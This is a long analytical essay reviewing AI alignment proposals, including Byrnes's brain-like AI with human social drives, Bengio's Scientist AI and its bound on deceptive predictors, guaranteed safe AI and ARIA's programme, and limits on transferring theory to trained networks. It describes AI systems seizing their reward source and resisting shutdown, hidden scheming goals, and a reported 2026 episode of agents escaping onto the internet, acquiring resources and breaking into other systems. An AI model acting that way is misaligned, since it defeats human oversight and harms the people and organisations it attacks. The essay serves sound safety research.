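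The alternative is to build something like human social drives into the reward function, and the human examples do help with that approach. But Byrnes's biggest concern is that these drives may make people decent only because people think at human speed, live in a human society and have limited power over one another. He suspects that these conditions may have to hold for as long as the AI runs, not only during training. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than people would wait the equivalent of four days for a reply that took a person an hour, and a much more powerful AI would have little to fear from anyone's disapproval.

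Byrnes has argued both sides, at length, of whether human-like honesty would survive in a far more powerful AI. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A far more capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so this restraint would disappear. But Byrnes dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he readily disagrees in public with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he cares about being honest, beyond any fear of the consequences, and that an AI could have such a motive too, although it would not arise automatically.

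This is one man's introspection, so it is weak evidence. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed sane and fairly humble. But Byrnes concedes that Lee never had absolute power. No human example can show what social drives would do in an agent that could overpower everyone else.

### What changed in 2026

Byrnes compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud, and at the end of the year he still couldn't say what an AI with human-like social drives would do. He spent four months of 2026 on that question and ended up much more pessimistic about planting desires than about using social drives. He would most like to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that enjoys working out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and sincerely explains its conclusions to people, even when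 they don't want to hear them.

To explain how an AI might come to take pride in honesty, he describes Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob might do this to win the approval of friends who admire wine experts. Or he might love wine, so he comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud of resembling them.

Byrnes distrusts approval as a way to make an AI honest, because seeming honest wins approval as well as being honest does and is probably easier to learn. He would rather start by giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. The AI might then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and Approval Reward would make it proud to be like them. He admits that the plan sounds like a Rube Goldberg machine and that the AI would share one of his own traits. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the others he knows of are worse.

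Byrnes's basic assumptions have not changed. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats his previous year's account of the danger "with minor updates". He still believes the cortex's learning algorithm is different from large language models and more powerful.

### Marblestone's case for the research

Marblestone divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored the third, which concerns what an AI should learn to aim for. Evolution has shaped such signals in animals for hundreds of millions of years. Animals get intermediate rewards for things like play and exploration, because an animal rewarded only for surviving or reproducing might die before it could learn from the signal.

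Several findings fit the two-part model. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if the Steering Subsystem contains many specialised rules while the cortex mostly needs a general way to learn. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and encourage the animal to seek company.

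Songbirds offer evidence that rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises its own thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memory, so the brain must compare the bird's singing with the memorised song before issuing the reward. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

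These results support the general idea of a complicated innate teacher, but none tests the circuit Byrnes proposes for compassion. Marblestone, who has collaborated with Byrnes, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He estimates that a proper test would require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Disputed neuroscience

Many scientists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby believe it contains specialised innate modules. Others compare evolution to pre-training and believe a baby's cortex starts with useful abilities. If either group is right, evolution might have been able to attach a reward directly to an innate concept such as social status, and the brain would not need Byrnes's elaborate solution.

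Byrnes replies that genes can't specify such abstract concepts. He compares the task to editing an image classifier's training code so that the classifier ends up confused about the tyres of one specific car. No edit would work unless the programmer could also control the training images. The comparison assumes that the cortex starts out as random as an image classifier does, which his opponents deny.

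He writes that if his neuroscience is wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series too. That may be too harsh, because the developers of any AI that learns its concepts from scratch would still have to connect rewards to unlabelled patterns, even if the brain had never faced that problem. But they could no longer assume that evolution had found a solution they could copy.

### Ordinary drives and terrible acts

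People with normal social drives have started wars and run death camps, so an AI with the same drives might be dangerous too. Byrnes agrees that nobody should copy human drives unchanged. His argument requires only that some people have motives we would want an AI to have, and that researchers can find out which drives and experiences produced them. He plans to study personality differences for this reason, on the theory that they reflect how strong each person's innate drives are.

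Human motives are harder to copy because they depend on upbringing as well as the hypothalamus, and an AI won't have a human body or grow up in a human family. One critic of Byrnes's work added that human moral development may depend partly on the limits of human minds. If so, a design that is trustworthy at human level might stop being trustworthy with ten times the resources. Byrnes answered that unusually inventive people don't seem to have worse motives than everyone else, and asked whether the critic would expect to turn malign if given more time to think. His answer offers some reassurance about modest increases in ability, but the range of human talent is narrow compared with the increase that worries the critic.

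### Language models that keep improving

Byrnes's plans are for an AI that learns the way the brain does, but companies are mostly improving language models. In January 2026 he argued that these models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them fairly obedient but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. He wrote that the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short" of founding and growing a large company without human help.

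Events over the following months did not support the view that progress would soon stall. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that automated hours of software work in 2025. By the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet, coordinated with one another to acquire resources, and broken into other companies' systems. These agents fell short of founding a company, but they acted more independently than Byrnes's picture of a tool that needs constant direction suggests. Their behaviour also weakens his claim that imitation keeps such models obedient.

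Overall AI progress has been fast, though slower than some predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measured progress with a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

Byrnes reasonably argues that researchers should prepare for several kinds of AI, because nobody knows which will become dangerous first. He estimates that technical alignment research on anything other than language models receives well under 1% of the roughly $150 million a year that funders spend on AI safety. Even a modest chance of brain-like AI could justify more than that. In January he expected superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he acknowledged that it might arrive earlier or later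 than that. But if language models become powerful enough to take over AI research before then, a plan for their successors may come too late to matter. Marblestone concedes that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain would contribute little to AI safety.

### Research that could hasten the danger

To copy human motives, researchers have to study the brain, and what they learn could help someone build the AI that Byrnes fears. He reduces this risk by concentrating on the Steering Subsystem. He says neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how the brain learns to get more reward, but almost none on what its reward function is. Knowing how the brain learns would help anyone who wanted to build a powerful learner, but knowing its reward function matters more for making one safe.

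The separation is only partial. Byrnes says the Steering Subsystem includes drives, such as curiosity, that a brain-like AI may need to become intelligent at all. Marblestone presents training signals as the neglected ingredient of AI in general, so companies have a reason to use the same discoveries to make more capable systems.

The researchers also cannot count on others to be careful. Byrnes reports that most people trying to build brain-like AI are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly, and that most dismiss the risk of human extinction or consider it easy to solve. Some staff at his own employer, the Astera Institute, are trying to build such an AI. He urges readers not to start their own projects in the hope of being the responsible ones, because many existing groups, including Astera, began that way.

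## Designs with a formal safety argument

Byrnes hopes to give AI good motives, while Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would rather build an AI that has none. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without trying to bring about any outcome. Bengio and others also propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a separate program checks an AI's plans, whatever its motives.

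Both designs come with a mathematical argument for their safety. A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, which may differ a good deal from the system people run, so the proof's value depends on how closely the two match.

### An AI that only predicts

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compares today's models to actors. Pre-training teaches them to imitate people, and later training teaches them to please people. He would prefer to train something like a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say.

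Imitation is risky because a model that copies people's writing may pick up their goals, such as staying alive. Rewards carry a different risk, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper that introduced the design, illustrates with a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown, it can take the fish without doing the tricks. Similarly, an AI that understood where its rewards came from might seize the computer that issues them, and then act against anyone who could switch it off.

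In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase an AI's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means to act. They work at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop this design.

The system would first be used to guard other AIs. Predicting that an action would hurt people requires a lot of knowledge but no goals. Bengio compares the arrangement to a prison, where the prisoners may be deceptive but the guard with the keys must not be.

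### Averaging over hypotheses

Scientist AI starts from a theory of ideal reasoning. An ideal Bayesian reasoner keeps every hypothesis that could explain its data, gives each one a weight, and averages their predictions:

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) P(*h* | *D*)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context and *D* is the data. The sum runs over all hypotheses *h*, and P(*h* | *D*) is the weight of each one given the data.

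Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent. If the body breaks the solvent down, a worker who handles it for a year has a 2% chance of falling ill. If it builds up in the liver, the chance is 50%. Chemists start out 90% confident that the body breaks it down. Then a blood test gives a result that is three times as likely if the solvent builds up. The odds were 9 to 1 and are now 9 to 3, so the weights are 75% and 25%. The predicted chance of illness is

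0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.14

A system that used only the more likely hypothesis would have answered 2%. Averaging the two is more cautious, because a dangerous possibility still affects the answer until the evidence rules it out.

This is roughly AIXI without the part that chooses actions, and like AIXI, it can't be computed in full. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. The loss would reach zero only if every answer matched the ideal one. Another trained component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements that bear on a question, like the steps in a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is.

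"Honest" here means that the Predictor aims at the ideal probabilities and its answers don't depend on any preference about what happens, though they can still be wrong.

### Separating claims from facts

Most training text consists of things people said, and some of those people were lying or mistaken. Bengio and colleagues propose relabeling the text before training. If a candidate in a job interview says "I agree with you", the new label would be that the candidate said this, which is true even if the candidate said it only to get the job. They would label measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as an act of communication, with its source and date.

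The Predictor also has to learn which claims are true. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. If hundreds of unconnected people write that a river flooded, the simplest explanation is usually that it did. A user could then ask about the flood itself instead of what people would say about it.

Relabelling also lets the system learn from contested claims without judging whether they are true. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "torture is wrong" can be true, but they can agree about who said it. Bengio and colleagues concede that the system might never arrive at the moral truth, and they claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely either true or false.

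They list what the relabelling must achieve but give no finished method. They also assume that the Predictor will understand plain statements of fact in subjects such as politics, where its data contain almost nothing but claims. If it doesn't, its answer to "Is X true?" might only be a guess at what a respectable source would say. They expect consistency to prevent this, since a fact has to fit with measurements, translations and contradictory reports, but they say experiments have yet to confirm it.

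### Indifference to consequences

Suppose a developer releases several programs that forecast bank failures and keeps the one whose forecasts come true most often. This method of selection favours forecasts that cause the failures they predict, which a program could produce by alarming depositors into withdrawing their money, even though the developer never asked for this.

Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection. They would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, and no part of training could reward, penalise or choose a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers could add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

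They also express this indifference mathematically. Let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. A Predictor *Q* is "consequence-invariant" if, for every such swap,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

In one of their examples, a value moves one step left or right along a number line at random, and each forecast the system announces affects the odds. Nothing in the past favours either direction, so swapping left and right is a permitted swap. If a consequence-invariant Predictor pushes the value towards +5 when it is to the right of zero, it must push just as hard towards −5 when it is to the left. It therefore can't drive the value to +5 from every starting point. It could drive the value to zero, however, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged.

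Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian answer is consequence-invariant. A partly trained network's answers almost certainly aren't, so they require only that the training process treat mirror-image Predictors alike. They admit that this requirement is strong and that outside tests could hardly confirm it.

### Why deceptive predictors should be rare

The main theorem concerns the chance that training which never rewards manipulation still produces a manipulative Predictor by accident. The theorem assumes a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the chance of the harm too much even with the guardrail in place.

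The argument has three premises:

1. The harms in question require many errors that fit together.
2. Among Predictors with about the same loss, very few make errors that fit together in this way.
3. Training doesn't make such Predictors much more common, because it never takes consequences into account.

The theorem then gives a limit:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If *C* is instead a trillion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem is no evidence of safety.

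The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that *C* exists. The proof's value depends on how large *C* and *R* are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

To suggest how small *R* might be, they imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 healthy users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

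They point out that the tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't require. If the errors always occurred together, the share would be one in a hundred. Dung and Mai's calculation about ten safeguards had the same weakness. Errors in a neural network can easily occur together, because one mechanism inside it can affect thousands of answers. For example, a single hidden goal could cause all 10,000 errors.

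Bengio and colleagues answer that a harmful pattern of errors is rare among Predictors with the same loss, whatever its cause, and that nothing in training pushes networks towards it. The second claim is convincing for direct rewards. But training doesn't pick evenly among networks with the same loss. A network has to represent scheming in some form to predict what scheming people will do, and nobody knows how much closer that brings the network to scheming. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental connections in *C* but expect them to be weak.

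They suggest a test that could prove them wrong, in which researchers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones at each level of loss. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but *R* could still be too large even if researchers found none, because the search might have missed some.

### Predictions that alter events

A forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose the system is forecasting whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5% chance, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one to give.

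A consistent forecast *q* has to satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(announce *q*))

where "do" means that the Predictor treats the announcement as something done to the world from outside and works out what would follow. For the bank, 5% and 90% both satisfy the equation. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to ordinary code outside the network, which would follow a written rule that people can inspect, such as "give the forecast that leads to less harm". If no forecast is consistent, the code would choose the one that comes closest.

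This is a good answer to the worry that the network would secretly choose the future it prefers. However, whether the bank survives now depends on a rule someone wrote, so the system as a whole does steer events, and its safety depends partly on whether that rule is sensible.

### Finding out what a system knows

A model trained on human answers may encode the correct answer internally but output the one a person would have given. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this internal information "eliciting latent knowledge".

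Bengio and colleagues think their design solves part of this problem. Users could ask about facts instead of claims, and the Explainer would have to write its reasons in plain sentences. The Predictor's estimates for those sentences would feed into the final answer, so training would penalise reasons that sounded good but didn't support the conclusion.

They acknowledge that the network might also hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that part of it might learn to give coherent explanations while subtly distorting the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the theorem to make this unlikely. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The claim that it won't lie is only as reliable as the estimates of *C* and *R*.

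### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers the whole range of Predictors that training might produce, so nobody can use it to certify a particular network by examining that network. It also measures harm by what the ideal Bayesian reasoner would judge from the training data alone. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the ideal reasoner will miss the danger, and a Predictor that agrees with it will count as safe.

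Bengio and colleagues must also assume that the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this. If each of 100 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.05, each might pass the check, but together they would multiply the odds by about 130.

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, data chosen to cause harm, or groups of Predictors that interact. It also does not cover agents built around a Predictor, which is an important gap because LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as the direction of its current research. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the design will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The theorem gives no reason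 to expect otherwise once someone adds goals and the means to act.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. In its announcement, LawZero calls their argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes ways to test those assumptions. LawZero also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is premature because the paper reports no trained Predictor that could support the claim.

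LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and started with $40 million from philanthropic donors. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn only from relabelled data, so they don't want to start from an existing language model. But a guard has to understand the plans of the AIs it watches, so LawZero would have to keep up with much richer companies while training its own model from scratch.

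### Checking outputs instead of minds

Guaranteed safe AI requires no theory of how the AI thinks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want AI developers to give the kind of assurance engineers give about bridges. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

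Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model here is separate from whatever the AI uses to predict its surroundings. People can inspect the world model even if they can't interpret the AI's internals.

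The method relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find. For example, an AI that designs a controller to keep a power grid stable can also supply a certificate, a formula *V* that measures how far the grid is from its normal state. If *V* is zero only in the normal state and keeps falling towards zero everywhere else, the grid will return to normal. In a very simple case, where the controller halves the deviation *x* at each step, *V* = *x*² falls to a quarter of its value each time. For a real grid, finding a suitable formula may take an enormous search. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes that AI do the search and a small, trusted program check the result. The check would work even if the AI were dishonest, because a false certificate would fail it.

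The proof is about an output and a world model, so the output can still do harm if the world model leaves something out, even when the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proven connection to the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications also vary widely in difficulty. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must avoid collisions, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world.

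*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats imperfect specifications as a problem for any approach based on formal certification. It recommends that a guardrail block an action if any plausible reading of the specification makes a violation too likely. A Scientist AI used as this guardrail could help when a specification is vague, but it would block some harmless actions and would not provide formal proof of safety.

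### The steps that a proof leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby credit these proposals with going further than other AI safety frameworks they examined. But they object that the three components correspond to only three of the eight steps into which they divide the engineering of critical systems: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. The proposals leave out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the most important and difficult steps, and the most likely to go wrong.

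They accept that the proposal may include the missing steps implicitly. A good world model would help engineers look for hazards. But a verifier can check only for dangers that someone has written into the specification, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes came from a danger that the requirements had left out.

### Modelling people and society

A general-purpose AI's environment includes people, who are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They say such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

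Designers can specify a set of possible human behaviours and have a verifier check that the AI is safe for every one of them, so they don't need to predict what each person will do. For a self-driving car, the set might include a pedestrian stepping into the road at any speed a person can run. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop in time.

This works well where physics limits what people can do, but less well where an AI affects them through what it tells them. A patient might react to medical advice in almost any way, including by doing the opposite. If the set contains every possible reaction, the verifier must reject nearly all advice. If the designers leave some reactions out, they need a theory of human behaviour to justify the omission. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people adapt to a system and find uses for it that its makers never planned.

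Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1% at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for 100 steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer, falling to about 37% for 1,000 steps.

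They also argue that an AI could seize power only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. But such an AI could choose a plan whose effects were unusually easy to predict, while the verifier's model has to be right about whatever the AI proposes. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret, whereas people should be able to audit the verifier's model.

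The best reply from proponents is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so critics can find and dispute false ones. This is a good reason to build such models even where no one can offer a strong guarantee, but it doesn't show that guarantees for power grids will extend to whole societies.

### ARIA's change of course

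Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions.

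ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for the programme, but in 2025 it cancelled the competition for the money shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that these models would soon be able to do most of what the programme needed, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

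Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. She moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI.

The programme's funding for tools supports four kinds of work. Mathematicians are looking for a common language for describing systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. Engineers are designing a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs at once. Other teams are developing ways for people to write and audit specifications, and studying who should decide what risks are acceptable. A separate part of the programme funds applications. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

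Cybersecurity is the first application. An earlier American programme built software with formal proofs of its security, including the core of an operating system. The software withstood expert attackers' attempts to break into real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes that AI can do most of it. ARIA reports that Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

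Software suits these methods because its makers can describe exactly what a firewall should let through without a model of society. But the proof would be about the firewall rather than the actions of a powerful AI. A verified firewall could protect a water system from a dangerous AI without making that AI any safer.

The programme still has to trust AI to some extent. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the specification expresses what people wanted, and Ammann expects AI to help people write specifications too. One question she leaves open is whether the most advanced models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

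## Why a theory of cognition may not apply to trained networks

Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI and cognitive emulation would all use trained networks, because nobody knows how to write a program by hand that understands a customer's letter or forecasts a bank failure. A theory of human minds or ideal reasoning helps with these networks only if it is also true of them.

Suppose a theorem establishes that every agent of some kind *C* is safe. To conclude that a particular network is safe, its makers need to know one of two further things:

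- the network is an agent of kind *C*; or
- it differs from an agent of kind *C* by at most a known amount ε, and the theorem still holds for agents that differ by that much.

Whether a network belongs to *C* depends on what it would do in every situation, or on how it works inside. The transfer objection is that training checks neither, because it only lowers the average loss on a sample of examples.

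Nayebi's proofs, for instance, concern an agent that always picks the action with the highest weighted total of five utilities. Suppose developers reward a network according to that total, and it learns to wait for human approval in a million training tasks. It may have learned to maximise the total or, if all the tasks were office work, to wait only when a task looks like office work. Both habits would earn the same rewards, but the proofs don't cover a network with the second one.

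A low average error doesn't give us ε either. A network that departs from the ideal in one situation out of ten million has almost the same average loss as a perfect one, but that situation might be its only chance to seize power. Trained networks may still belong to *C*, but someone has to show that they do.

### The clock and the pizza

Training has produced different mechanisms for the same task in networks small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, solved it with a method later researchers called the Clock. The network represented each number as an angle, added the angles and read the answer from the sum.

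Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and found that some used another method, which they named the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, it would work like this:

1. Mark the two numbers on the rim, for example 10 and 3.
2. Find the point halfway between them, which is inside the circle.
3. Find which line through the centre this point is on. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the line that runs from half past twelve to half past six. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7.

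Both methods give each possible answer *c* a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. For the numbers *a* and *b*, the scores are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on an ordinary clock. Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3, and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, so this method can't tell these sums apart, even though their answers are 8, 10 and 12.

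No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The networks made up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

They had good evidence that the mechanisms differed. When they isolated single circles in the first of these networks, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so a small change to either number's representation should affect the output in the same way. The two effects were almost the same in this network and much less similar in the Clock network.

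All the networks trained on the same data, but the method each one learned depended on its width, its random starting values, and the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each token influences the others. As the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

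The difference is harmless here because anyone can test all 3,481 possible sums. But an AI running a company might meet too many situations to test, so its makers would have to know which mechanism it had learned, and they could not infer that from good performance.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears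 in every set. The sets are approximate because they contain numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, instead of numbers with the same remainder.

This theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in several kinds of network and for clocks of very different sizes. This weakens the objection, because a mathematical theory correctly predicted something about what training would produce.

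But a shared template may not be detailed enough for safety. The Pizza handles opposite numbers poorly because it uses averaging, which is only one way to carry out the template, so someone who knew only the template would not know to look for the problem. Modular addition also has a simple structure that mathematicians understood long before anyone trained a network on it, while nobody has a comparable theory of how to run a company.

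### The bitter lesson

Developers could try to avoid the problem by building a system that works as their theory describes, instead of training a network and hoping that it does. The history of AI suggests that such systems tend to lose. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws this conclusion from four fields:

- In chess, researchers who had built in human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. They objected that this was not how people played.
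- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves overtook their work about 20 years after the chess match.
- In speech recognition, entrants to a competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
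- In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Deep networks replaced these methods and performed much better.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously. Search and learning can use the added power, but hand-built knowledge makes it harder to use. He concludes that programs modelled on "how we think we think" eventually fall behind.

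Sutton's essay drew both positive and negative reactions, according to Theory and Practice's *The Bittersweet Lesson*, and his own examples are open to criticism. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. People built that in because they knew an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton also treats Deep Blue as a victory for general search over human knowledge, while Conjecture used it as an example of laborious human design that a simpler learning program later surpassed. And because he chose his four fields for how clearly they show the pattern, they can't show how often it fails.

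Sutton's argument is about which systems perform best, so a weaker design might still be worth having if it were safer. The argument matters for safety mainly because companies tend to build whatever performs best. It counts most against cognitive emulation, which would build in the steps of human thought. It barely applies to Byrnes's proposal, since Sutton wants AI that "can discover like we can", and Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn nearly everything it knows.

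However, the more of its contents a system learns, the less its makers know about them. Heavy computation alone doesn't have this effect. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The transfer problem is hard because of learning, which is one of the two methods that Sutton expects to win.

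### Goals that nobody specified

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Programmers write readable code, but *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another supplement to the book, points out that this code adjusts the network's numbers and is not the resulting AI. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that a gardener can plant, water and weed around a tomato without knowing how the plant works.

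One of the book's supplements gives an example of how training can produce a way of comparing decimals that no designer would have chosen. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that, in one small model, the question strongly activated parts of the network associated with dates, the 11 September attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

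Comparing trained networks to plants can mislead. Trott notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that these systems are human artefacts, produced by research, engineering and product design. Developers have more influence over them than a gardener has over a tomato, because they choose the data, network architecture and rewards, and can change all of these and try again.

The fact that nobody specified a system's goals also doesn't show that those goals will be bad. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's views, holds that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". That conclusion also requires that few of the goals compatible with good behaviour in training would be acceptable later. Training can produce several mechanisms for one task, such as the Clock and the Pizza, but both of these add correctly. A critic writing for Lawfare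 lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that their book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

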